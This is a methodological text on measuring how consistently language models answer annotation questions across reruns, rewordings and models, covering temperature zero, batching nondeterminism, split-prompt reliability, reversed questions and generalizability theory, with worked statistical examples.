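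A model can agree with itself far more than with another model, as in the study of song lyrics. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same responses three times, with an ICC(3,1) of 0.977 and identical scores in all three runs 94% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha between Haiku and a second judge was only 0.63. Haiku ran at a temperature of zero, which makes a high ICC much easier to get.

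### What temperature zero does

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities, from which the software draws. Temperature controls how far the draw favors the leading token. If only "yes" and "no" are in play, with scores $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, the probability of yes at temperature $T$ is

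$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})/T}}.$$

If the score for "yes" is 0.2 higher than the score for "no", the model outputs "yes" 55% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.1. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the output is always "yes". Every $p_i$ becomes 0 or 1, so items at 55% and 99% are both recorded as 1, and the correlation between runs becomes 1 however hard the items are.

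Part of this improvement is real, because temperature zero removes the sampling noise, but the coefficient exaggerates it. Suppose the probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs at that temperature correlate at 0.33, and the answers from one run account for 33% of the variance in the underlying probabilities. At temperature zero, the correlation between runs rises to 1, but the answers from one run still account for only 75% of that variance, because they don't distinguish close calls from clear ones.

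A model's answers on close calls are the most likely to change when something else changes, such as the wording of the prompt. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a model judging at temperature zero agreed with two reruns of itself at kappas of 0.95 and 0.91, but kappa was only 0.68 after an equivalent rewording of the prompt.

### Why answers still change at temperature zero

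Those kappas are below 1, even though the procedure was deterministic in theory, because computers round the results of arithmetic. A computer that works out (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gets 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, so adding them in a different order can change its scores slightly.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the varying order of addition to *batching*. A server handles requests from many users together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how it splits up the sums. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, but the paper points out that a graphics processor gives exactly the same result when it repeats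 a matrix multiplication. The lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the lab switched to *batch-invariant* routines, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

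*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines a source of variation that remains when the server handles one request at a time. Servers often save their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. This reuse also changes how the sums are grouped. Researchers who ask hundreds of questions about the same passage may well trigger it if they put the passage before the question.

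Rounding changes the answer only if the leading tokens are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities across 50 runs of several small models. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. This follows from the formula for $p$, since at temperature 1 a small change $\delta$ in the gap between the scores moves the probability by about $p(1-p)\delta$, which is 0.25$\delta$ at 50% and 0.01$\delta$ at 99%.

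Long answers are more likely to change between runs because they contain more near-ties between possible next words, and one different word can change everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one model that reasons at length before answering had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. For the two models that don't reason this way, it was under 2 points. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all the variation. A one-word yes or no should be much less likely to change than the answers from either kind of model.

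However, researchers can't run many current models at temperature zero. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested seven commercial models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, each through two services. The models labelled documents as satisfying a requirement, not satisfying it or leaving the matter open. Of the 14 combinations of model and service, eight rejected a temperature of zero and four accepted but ignored it. The chance that two runs on the same day gave different labels ranged from 0 to 14%. Older results at temperature zero may therefore be too optimistic for newer models. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) found a similar difference between older and newer models in grading student work. Over five runs, none of GPT-4.1's confidence labels changed at temperature zero, while 8% to 10% changed for two GPT-5 models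 whose minimum temperature is 1.

In Suzuki's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero and still changed its label on 4 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service, but on none through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated every label within a day, but one or two had changed by the next day. So reruns within a single session can miss some of the variation. They can also miss it by luck, because, as Suzuki notes, five identical answers to a prompt only rule out a chance above 45% that the label changes on each run.

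Researchers who host a model themselves have more control over whether its labels repeat. When Suzuki served Gemma 4 31B with eight requests at a time, the labels changed on 5 of 70 prompts with ordinary routines and on none with batch-invariant routines, which took 18% longer. The slowdown can be larger on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that required batch-invariant routines cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%.

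### Recording the probability of "yes"

A researcher can keep the information that is lost at temperature zero by recording the probability of an answer instead of the answer itself. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The researcher first adds together the probabilities of different spellings, such as "Yes" and "yes". If "yes" then has 0.54 and "no" has 0.44, the researcher records 0.54 / 0.98 = 0.55. On a rating scale, the researcher records the average score weighted by probability, so 60% on a score of 3 and 40% on a score of 4 gives 3.4.

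*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words from language models, describes how to calculate a rating from the model's answer probabilities, and its software uses this method. If the probabilities aren't available, the guide suggests running the model several times at its default temperature and averaging the ratings. Averaging $k$ runs divides the noise variance by $k$. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the stable variance is 0.16 and the noise variance is 0.09, so averaging five runs raises reliability from 0.64 to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.018) = 0.90. If the model answers immediately, the probabilities from a single run give the value that these averages approach.

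The probability a model gives its answer is a less useful measure of how close the choice was when the model reasons first. By the time it writes "yes", its reasoning has usually determined the answer, so the probability of "yes" is close to 1 even if another run would have reached "no". Repeated runs are then the only way to find out how close the choice was.

A probability of 0.55 for "Does the text mention a place?" describes how strongly this model leans toward "yes" after this prompt. It does not mean that the text half mentions a place, or that the model would be right 55% of the time on such texts. If the text mentions a hospital but no place, a model that wrongly counts every hospital as a place could give it 0.99 in every run.

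### Three judges, three runs

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how consistently language models judge text. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and a model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 each judged the same material three times, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6.

The study used three benchmarks. In SummaC, the judge labels a summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. In SummEval, it rates summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In MT-Bench, it picks which of two chatbots did better in a conversation, or marks a tie. The table gives alpha between the three runs and balanced accuracy on SummaC. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50%.

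| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

These figures are low for raters repeating their own judgments. If a judge called half the summaries inconsistent, an alpha of 0.33 would mean two of its runs agreed only about two thirds of the time. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of conversations. On SummEval, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 repeated their scores for coherence and consistency fairly well, but all three judges repeated their fluency scores poorly.

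Haldar and Hockenmaier tried to raise the SummaC alphas by adding ten worked examples to the prompt and by asking the judges to think step by step, but neither helped. They also found that alpha hardly changed with more runs, which is expected because alpha describes the reliability of a single answer. Extra runs only make the estimate more precise, unless the researcher combines the answers.

A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 the vote was more accurate than the best single run. Turning sampling off, so that the judge always picks the most likely token, lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average run. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that consistency reduces performance, but the evidence is weak because none of these drops is larger than one standard deviation between single runs. The results do show that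 perfectly repeatable answers were no more accurate than a typical run with sampling on.

For a one-word answer, the result of a vote and the unsampled answer should converge as the number of runs grows. But when a judge reasons first, picking the most likely token at each step follows a single line of reasoning, which may not end in the verdict the judge reaches most often. That could explain why the vote beat the unsampled answer for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3. Llama 3.1 isn't a reasoning model, yet its gap of 3 points is as wide as DeepSeek-R1's. However, its accuracy varied by about two points from run to run, so chance may account for much of its gap.

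On MT-Bench, the judges' agreement with people was 0.24, 0.39 and 0.43, in the order of the table, which was lower than their agreement with themselves. People agreed with one another at only 0.48. Nobody asked the same people twice, so we don't know how consistent each person was.

### Fifty trials per question

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used far fewer items and far more repetitions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two responses to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task, at temperature 1. The *flip rate*, the share of trials that differ from the majority verdict for that task, averaged 13.3% for one judge and 13.9% for the other.

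There is a split behind these averages like the one between the two imaginary models above. The median flip rates were only 4% and 6%, and each judge gave the same verdict in every trial on at least eight tasks. But on eight tasks, each judge had a flip rate above 20%. One task reached 56%, and a rate above 50% is possible because a tie counts as a third verdict. A single trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% agreement took 11 trials on average, but 50 were not enough for the less stable half of the tasks.

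Two runs disagree more often than the flip rate, because either run may be the one that departs from the majority verdict. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of $f$, they differ with probability $2f(1-f)$, or 18% of the time when the flip rate is 10%. Yagubyan's estimate that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun is therefore too low, because it uses the average flip rate itself.

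At temperature zero, with ten trials per task, the flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching. The order of the two responses is another possible cause, because it was random in the main experiment and apparently in this one too. A judge that favors the first response will change its verdict when the order changes, even if the model has no randomness. GPT-4o-mini did seem to favor the first response.

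The judges also scored each response separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times. ICC(2,1) was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan had deliberately chosen good responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4, so their quality varied little. Repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6. If response quality had varied with a standard deviation of 2, the same noise would have given an ICC of 4 / (4 + 0.36) = 0.92.

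### From judging quality to asking about concepts

"Which response is better?" is harder to answer than "Does the text mention a place?", particularly when the two responses are similar in quality. Concept questions probably have more clear cases, so models should change their answers less often. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) offers some support for this. DeepSeek answered 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times, in free text. Answers to descriptive questions, such as which data the researchers used, had an average similarity of 0.75 between runs, compared with 0.66 for all questions. Answers to questions that asked for an assessment were less similar. However, these figures measure similarity between passages of text, so they can't be treated as correlations between yes/no answers.

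Some concepts also require a good deal of judgment. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), GPT-4 and GPT-4o marked 11 distorted patterns of thinking as present or absent, in five runs. The design resembles a question set, with a separate kappa for each label. Agreement between runs, averaged over the labels, was only "moderate to substantial", which usually means a kappa between about 0.4 and 0.8. The question "Does the sentence express skepticism?" is probably more like these questions than the one about places.

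As with kappa, a low base rate can lower the correlation between runs, even for an easy question. Suppose that 2 of 100 fragments plainly mention a volcano and always get a yes, ten mention smoke or a mountain and get a yes 20% of the time, and the other 88 never get one. Two runs would agree on 97% of the fragments but correlate at only 0.58, because about half of the yeses in each run come from the ten doubtful fragments. Averaging five runs would raise the reliability to 0.88.

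## Asking the question in other words: split-prompt reliability

A model can give the same answers on every run and still change them when someone rephrases the question. "Does the text mention a place?" and "Does the text refer to a place?" look interchangeable, and most researchers would use whichever came to mind first.

*Split-prompt reliability* measures how consistent the differences between items are when the question is reworded. The idea comes from exams, where psychologists mark two halves of a test separately and check whether the same students do well on both. Here the wordings correspond to the exam questions and the items to the students.

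### The procedure

1. Write an even number $k$ of wordings and put each one to the model about every item.
2. Split the wordings at random into two halves.
3. For each item, average the answers within each half.
4. Correlate the two columns of averages over the items, and call the result $r$.
5. Calculate $2r/(1+r)$. This is the Spearman–Brown correction, which allows for each half having only half the wordings.
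6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for many random splits and average the results.

This invented example uses six fragments and four wordings. A is "Does the text mention a place?", B is "Is there any mention of a place?", C is "Does the text refer to a place?" and D is "Is there any reference to a place?"

| Fragment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| we drove all night to get to Memphis before the | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
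| they had put him in the hospital for three weeks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| he went back to where he had always been happy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| and I was standing there in the doorway just laughing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| she never said a word to me about the money | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| it was honestly the best day I can remember having | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A and B form one half, their averages are 1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0, and those of C and D are 1, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The two halves correlate at 0.38, or 0.55 after correction. Pairing A with C gives 0.77, or 0.87 after correction, and pairing A with D gives 0.82, or 0.90 after correction. The average of the three corrected values is 0.77.

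The split with A and B together gives a much lower value because it compares both "mention" wordings with both "refer" wordings, and the model treats "where he had always been happy" as a reference but not a mention. A researcher who saw this pattern in a larger sample should suspect that the two verbs have different meanings for the model. The individual splits are therefore worth checking as well as their average.

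Four wordings allow only three different splits, while ten allow 126 and twenty allow 92,378. Running more splits keeps the result from depending on how the wordings happened to be divided in any one split, but it adds no new wordings or items, so the range of results across splits is not a confidence interval. To get a confidence interval that accounts for the choice of items, the researcher can resample them, as with alpha.

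Like any correlation, split-prompt reliability barely registers a wording that raises the probability of "yes" equally for every text.

### Where the correction comes from

As before, treat each answer as a stable part $T$ plus an error, and suppose that the errors under different wordings are unrelated. If the total variance is 1 and a single wording has reliability $r$, the stable part has variance $r$ and the error has variance $1-r$. Averaging $m$ wordings divides the error variance by $m$, just as it does for runs, so the reliability of the average is

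$$r_m = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/m} = \frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}.$$

This is the general Spearman–Brown formula. The correction in step 5 uses $m = 2$ because the full set has twice as many wordings as each half.

If a single wording has a reliability of 0.5, the average of two has 0.67, the average of three has 0.75, and the average of four has 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.80. Solving the formula for $m$ gives the number of wordings needed to reach a target $R$:

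$$m = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}.$$

Starting from 0.3, it takes ten wordings to reach 0.8.

Split-prompt reliability is the reliability of the scores averaged over all the wordings, so a value of 0.8 from four wordings means that one wording alone has a reliability of about 0.5. A researcher who tests four wordings but uses only one in the analysis should report 0.5.

A mistake that the model makes under every wording becomes part of $T$ and raises the coefficient.

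Researchers also use this method to split responses or respondents instead of prompts. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) splits each person's written response in two, so differences between parts of a response count as error. The paper applies the correction only when the correlation is positive and otherwise treats reliability as undefined. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) splits a sample of survey respondents 1,000 times and notes that the correction is only approximate for rank correlations.

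### Why not split the question set?

Cronbach's alpha is a common shortcut for split-half reliability. For a table with $k$ columns,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of column $j$ and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of the row totals. In the example, the column variances add up to 0.944 and the totals have a variance of 2.22, so alpha is 0.77, the same as the average over the splits. (Despite the name, it is a different coefficient from Krippendorff's alpha.)

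This works because the four columns are versions of one question. Statistical software will also calculate Cronbach's alpha for a set of different questions, but the result has little to do with reliability. Suppose a model answers "Does the text mention a place?" and "Is the text in the past tense?" perfectly, and the two properties are unrelated. The variance of the totals then equals the sum of the column variances, so alpha is 0. Adding a near-duplicate of either question would raise alpha.

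Cronbach's alpha suits an exam because the examiner adds up the marks and wants all the questions to measure the same ability. For the same reason, Zhu could use KR-20, the version of alpha for yes/no answers, on checklists that produce a total score. But someone who enters 29 questions into a regression as separate variables wants them to measure different things, so each question needs its own set of wordings and its own reliability coefficient.

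### When two wordings are equivalent

Messing's requirement that all the wordings measure the same thing is easy to break. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for models that judge text, broke it in an earlier version. One of its prompts reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made every model look less stable than it was.

Bellibatlu and colleagues now check each pair of prompts automatically. Both prompts must allow the same set of answers, each answer must mean the same thing in both, both must use the vocabulary of their task, and the two must not be near-copies. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" pass these checks. The researchers acknowledge that the checks can't show that two prompts require the same judgment, since one phrasing may set a stricter standard than the other.

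Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each prompt and asked people to rate whether the versions required the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100. In one pair, a model judges whether a chatbot's response is "understandable" under one wording and "clear and easy to comprehend" under the other. A long, clumsy explanation could be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so some of the disagreement between the answers may be legitimate.

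Automatic measures of similarity in meaning are a poor guide to whether two prompts will get consistent answers. The rewordings scored 0.93 on average, but pairs with higher scores did not get more consistent answers (the correlation was −0.11). How much a prompt appears to have changed is also a poor guide. Camuffo and colleagues reworded one annotation prompt while trying to preserve its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms changed the answers by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. When they rearranged the clauses, the answers differed from those of the other versions by 8 to 28 points.

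A split-prompt test should vary only the question and keep the answer format fixed, because changing the format can also affect the labels. *What's in a Prompt?* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025) found that asking older models for an explanation could greatly change the distribution of their labels, and that asking for numbers instead of labels reduced accuracy.

The most convincing check is to give the same wordings to people. Subasic and colleagues did this with ten annotators and 650 examples, and the annotators' Fleiss's kappa was 0.80, compared with an average of 0.40 for the models. That suggests most of the models' inconsistency doesn't come from differences in meaning between the wordings. However, Krippendorff's alpha for the same human annotations was only 0.63. The two coefficients are usually close, so people's advantage may be smaller than the difference in kappa. *Observational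 Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also reports that rewording tends to change answers on texts that people disagree about.

### Reversed questions

Direct wordings, in which "yes" always means the concept is present, can share a bias toward "yes". Suppose that 20 of 100 texts plainly mention a place, 60 plainly don't, and 20 are unclear, and that the model answers "yes" for all the unclear ones. Every direct wording then gets the same 40 yeses, and split-prompt reliability is 1.

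A reversed question, such as "Is the text free of any mention of a place?", exposes the bias. The model says yes to the 60 texts that don't mention a place, and it again says yes to the 20 unclear ones. After the researcher swaps the ones and zeros in the reversed answers, only 20 texts count as mentioning a place. The correlation between the direct and reversed answers is 0.61.

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, separate the judgment from the bias with two formulas. If $q_1$ is the share of texts that count as mentioning a place under the direct question and $q_2$ is the share under the reversed one, then

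$$s = \frac{q_1+q_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{q_1-q_2}{2}.$$

In the example, $s$ is 0.30 and $b$ is +0.10, where a positive $b$ means a bias toward "yes". Averaging the direct and reversed answers for each text gives the unclear texts a value of 0.5, which describes them fairly.

People tend to agree with what a survey question asserts, so researchers have tested whether models do the same. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five older models on legal texts with paired questions, such as whether they agree and whether they disagree that a sentence is a definition. Braun concluded that in English the models lean toward "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement.

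The published counts don't support that conclusion. A consistent rater answers yes to exactly one question in each pair, so half of all the answers should be yes. GPT-4o answered yes 49% of the time, and the other four models 60% to 65%. Braun compared the number of noes to the "disagree" question with the number of negative answers to a neutral version. But a no to the "disagree" question is a positive answer, so the noes should be compared with the positive answers to the neutral version. By that comparison, all five models gave too few noes.

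Huang and colleagues found a bias toward "no" in 2026 models. They asked eight models, in six languages, whether the behavior in short stories was wrong and whether it was right. The average $b$ was −0.11, with −0.10 for Claude Opus 5 and −0.05 for GPT-6.1 sol. Some of this may not be bias, because an act can be neither right nor wrong. Consistent with this, the effect was largest for stories about acceptable behavior. Questions about whether a text does or doesn't mention a place avoid this problem, because one of the two must be true. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models are strongly biased toward "yes" and others toward "no", so researchers can't assume which way a model is biased.

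### Negated questions

English speakers can use both "yes" and "no" to confirm a negative, so a negated question such as "Doesn't the text mention a place?" doesn't reliably reverse the original question. Models' answers are ambiguous in the same way. Huang and colleagues asked models for a sentence beginning with "yes" or "no" and had another model read the whole sentence. The first word contradicted the rest of the sentence in 3% of replies to plain questions and 31% of replies to negated ones.

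The meaning of "yes" also depended on how the question was negated. After English questions such as "Don't you think it was wrong?", "yes" meant "it was wrong" and "no" meant the opposite in 99% of replies. After questions such as "Do you not agree with it?", "yes" meant "I agree with it" and "no" meant the opposite in only 22%.

The models' judgments changed less between plain and negated questions than their "yes" and "no" answers suggested. Scores for the stories based on the full sentences correlated at 0.94 between the two wordings, while scores based on "yes" and "no" correlated at 0.73. A low correlation after a negated question may therefore show only that the researcher misread the answers. It is safer to use a reversed question without "not", or to have the model choose between two labelled statements, one saying that the text mentions a place and one saying that it doesn't.

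### Early tests on annotation

*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2025) measured repeatability and sensitivity to wording on 12 annotation tasks, including judging the tone of news articles and deciding whether a senator's tweet contained populist language. Its *Prompt Stability Score* is Krippendorff's alpha, calculated either between runs of one prompt or between paraphrases of it. The score describes a single wording, unlike split-prompt reliability.

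The main model was GPT-3.5, now several generations old. Across 30 runs of the same prompt on up to 500 texts, most tasks scored above 0.8. For the second test, a paraphrasing program wrote ten versions of each prompt at each of 25 temperature settings, with looser paraphrases at higher settings. Scores generally fell as the temperature rose, but for some tasks they fell quickly even at low settings. When Barrie and colleagues repeated the four least stable tasks with a newer OpenAI model, scores improved on all of them except guessing how people voted from profiles that left out party and ideology.

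Some of the paraphrases were garbled. Barrie and colleagues consider this useful because it shows how far a prompt can degrade before the answers change. They also found that many of the low-scoring paraphrases had kept their meaning. Still, the scores reflect both the model's sensitivity to wording and the paraphraser's mistakes. The original prompts may also have made the answers less stable. The prompt for news articles, one of the least stable tasks, asked for "positive or negative" and then offered "neutral" as a third answer. Barrie and colleagues suggest inspecting the prompt when a score falls below 0.8, which seems sensible. A low score needn't rule out averaging the answers from several wordings, since an alpha of 0.5 between wordings implies a reliability of about 0.91 for the average of ten.

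*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) tested 20 wordings of one instruction, half of them formal and half conversational, at temperature zero. The models had to sort 500 questions from the TREC dataset by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a number or a location. Across the wordings, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%. Its best wording began "Examine the meaning of the question", and its worst began "If someone asks the following question". Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 39.2% to 75.6%. These models are also old, but with 500 questions the gaps are far too wide to be chance.

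Liu's measure, *Inter-Prompt Reliability*, is the raw agreement between two wordings, averaged over all pairs. For GPT-4o mini it was 0.71. When Liu replaced single wordings with majority votes over ten wordings, agreement between votes rose to about 0.95. Some of this gain may be artificial. If the groups of ten were drawn at random from the same 20 wordings, any two groups would share five on average, which would raise their agreement. Split halves avoid this problem because they share no wordings.

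Liu also argues that models are more stable on tasks that depend on factual knowledge, based on a second test in which models rated the truth of political statements. Accuracy varied less between wordings on that test. But when Liu counted only identical labels as agreement, pairs of wordings agreed on 46% to 71% of statements, no better than the average for GPT-4o mini on the sorting task.

### Paraphrase splits and newer models

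Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, come closest to the procedure described here, though they measured stereotypes instead of asking questions. They calculated how strongly nine open models associate a group with a trait, using the probabilities the models assign to sentences such as "Boys are good at math". Each stereotype had about ten paraphrases. They randomly split the paraphrases into two halves 200 times and compared the stereotype rankings from each half. The average rank correlation, which they call moderate, was between 0.62 and 0.68, depending on the measure.

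They report no Spearman–Brown correction. Applying it gives a reliability of roughly 0.76 to 0.81 for a full set of paraphrases, subject to the caveat about rank correlations. Each half has about five paraphrases, so the same formula gives only 0.25 to 0.3 for a single paraphrase. A study that tested each stereotype with one sentence would have measured mostly noise from the wording.

Bellibatlu and colleagues provide the best evidence on recent models. They tested 25 judges on 880 items, giving each judge two wordings of the question, each twice. This let them compare a judge's agreement between wordings with its agreement between repeats of the same wording. The table shows results for five of the judges on two tasks, labeling statements as factually correct or not and rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

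| Judge | Yes/no, same words | Yes/no, reworded | Rating, same words | Rating, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% | 90.2% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 96.0% | 91.6% | 73.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 94.8% | 90.4% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.2% | 90.4% | 74.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% | 100% | 66.8% |

Llama 3 8B, the oldest and smallest of these models, gave almost identical answers when the same prompt was repeated, yet rewording the prompt changed about one in nine of its yes/no answers and a third of its ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratings changed so often between identical prompts that there was less agreement for rewording to reduce, so the effect of rewording seems small. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave such cases out of their pooled results. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points on the yes/no task and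 18.1 points on the ratings. Coherence remained the least stable task even when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories.

Subasic and colleagues report less favorable results. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5, at a temperature close to zero. Fleiss's kappa averaged 0.89 between runs with the same prompt and 0.40 between different wordings of the prompt. For yes/no questions about whether a chatbot's response was interesting, specific, understandable or good overall, the average between wordings ranged from 0.26 to 0.39.

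The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the table shows raw agreement while Subasic and colleagues report kappa. On their yes/no items, the answer to the original wording matched the majority answer across the five wordings 94.7% of the time, so the low kappas may partly reflect how rare one of the answers was. The question "Is the response interesting?" is also more subjective than the question of whether a statement is true.

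The age of the models may also explain part of the difference. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.1, but they report how often the two models' answers matched, not how often GPT-5.1 gave the same answer across wordings.

Current models can also be sensitive to the wording of longer instructions. For *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote three paraphrases of a prompt that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had used to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not. On 1,000 tasks, the new labels matched the original ones 84% to 89% of the time. On the full exposure scale, the three paraphrases gave results slightly closer to one another than to the original results. Paraphrases by one model may share habits of phrasing, in which case split-prompt reliability calculated from them would be too high. Wordings from several people or models would be a better test.

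### Combining the wordings

For a question-answer feature, the average over wordings is usually more useful than a majority vote because it shows when the answers were nearly split. Subasic and colleagues compared the two methods on three datasets with human scores. Averages correlated with the human scores at 0.54 to 0.55, and votes at 0.44 to 0.47. Keeping only the items on which more than half the wordings agreed gave higher correlations, from 0.55 to 0.63, but these aren't comparable with the other figures because the hardest items were dropped.

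Repeating one wording ten times averages out only the noise between runs, while using ten different wordings also averages out the effects of phrasing. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared these approaches for scoring academic articles and found that varying the prompt only sometimes helps. Extra wordings can't help much if they barely change the answers, and a bad one can make the average worse.

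Testing four wordings of each of 29 questions means asking 116 questions about every text. But a researcher can estimate the coefficients on a sample and then decide which questions need more than one wording in the full analysis. Barrie and colleagues recovered the main patterns for most of their tasks from 2% of their data. Questions that rarely get a yes will need a larger sample.

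## Dividing the error among runs, wordings and models

A researcher can rerun a prompt, reword it or give it to another model, and correlate the new answers with the original ones. Suppose that for "Does the text mention a place?" two runs of the same prompt correlate at 0.80, two wordings given to the same model at 0.70, and two models given the same wording at 0.60. When both the model and the wording change, the correlation falls to 0.50. *Generalizability theory* relates these four correlations to one another and predicts how reliable an average of several answers will be.

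Generalizability theory divides the single error term of classical test theory by source, so a researcher can see which kind of repetition would reduce the error most. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published the first full account of it in 1972. Bayerl and Paul recommended it in *Identifying Sources of Disagreement* for finding out why human annotators disagree, and the same calculations work for models.

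### Splitting the variance

The theory writes the answer about item $i$ from model $m$, with wording $w$, on run $r$, as a sum:

$$X_{imwr} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_m + \nu_w + \nu_{mw} + \nu_{im} + \nu_{iw} + e_{imwr}.$$

$\mu$ is the overall average. The term $\nu_m$ is a model's general tendency to answer yes, $\nu_w$ is the effect of a wording on all models, and $\nu_{mw}$ is the extra effect of a wording on one particular model. If every item gets the same models and wordings, these three terms only shift whole columns of answers, so they don't affect the correlations above.

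The other terms do affect them. The item term $\nu_i$ is shared by all the answers about an item. The item-by-model term $\nu_{im}$ includes the disagreement between models over the unnamed hospital. The item-by-wording term $\nu_{iw}$ includes the different answers to "mention" and "refer" for "where he had always been happy". The leftover $e_{imwr}$ contains the noise between runs, plus anything peculiar to one combination of item, model and wording.

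The four correlations give the size of each part of the variance. Two answers from different models to different wordings share only the item, so their correlation of 0.50 is the item's share. Keeping the same model raises the correlation by 0.20, which is the item-by-model share. Keeping the same wording raises it by 0.10, which is the item-by-wording share. Two runs of the same prompt on the same model share all three parts, so their correlation is 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 is noise.

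### Six calls per item

Averaging divides each source of error by the number of different conditions that go into the average. With $n_m$ models, $n_w$ wordings and $n_r$ runs of every combination, the reliability of an item's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{im}}{n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{iw}}{n_w} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_m n_w n_r}}.$$

Extra runs reduce only the leftover noise. Extra wordings also reduce the item-by-wording error, and extra models also reduce the item-by-model error. The table applies the formula to the example for several ways of dividing six calls per item among runs, wordings and models.

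| Calls per item | Item-by-model error | Item-by-wording error | Leftover | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.50 |
| One model, one wording, six runs | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.60 |
| One model, six wordings | 0.200 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.67 |
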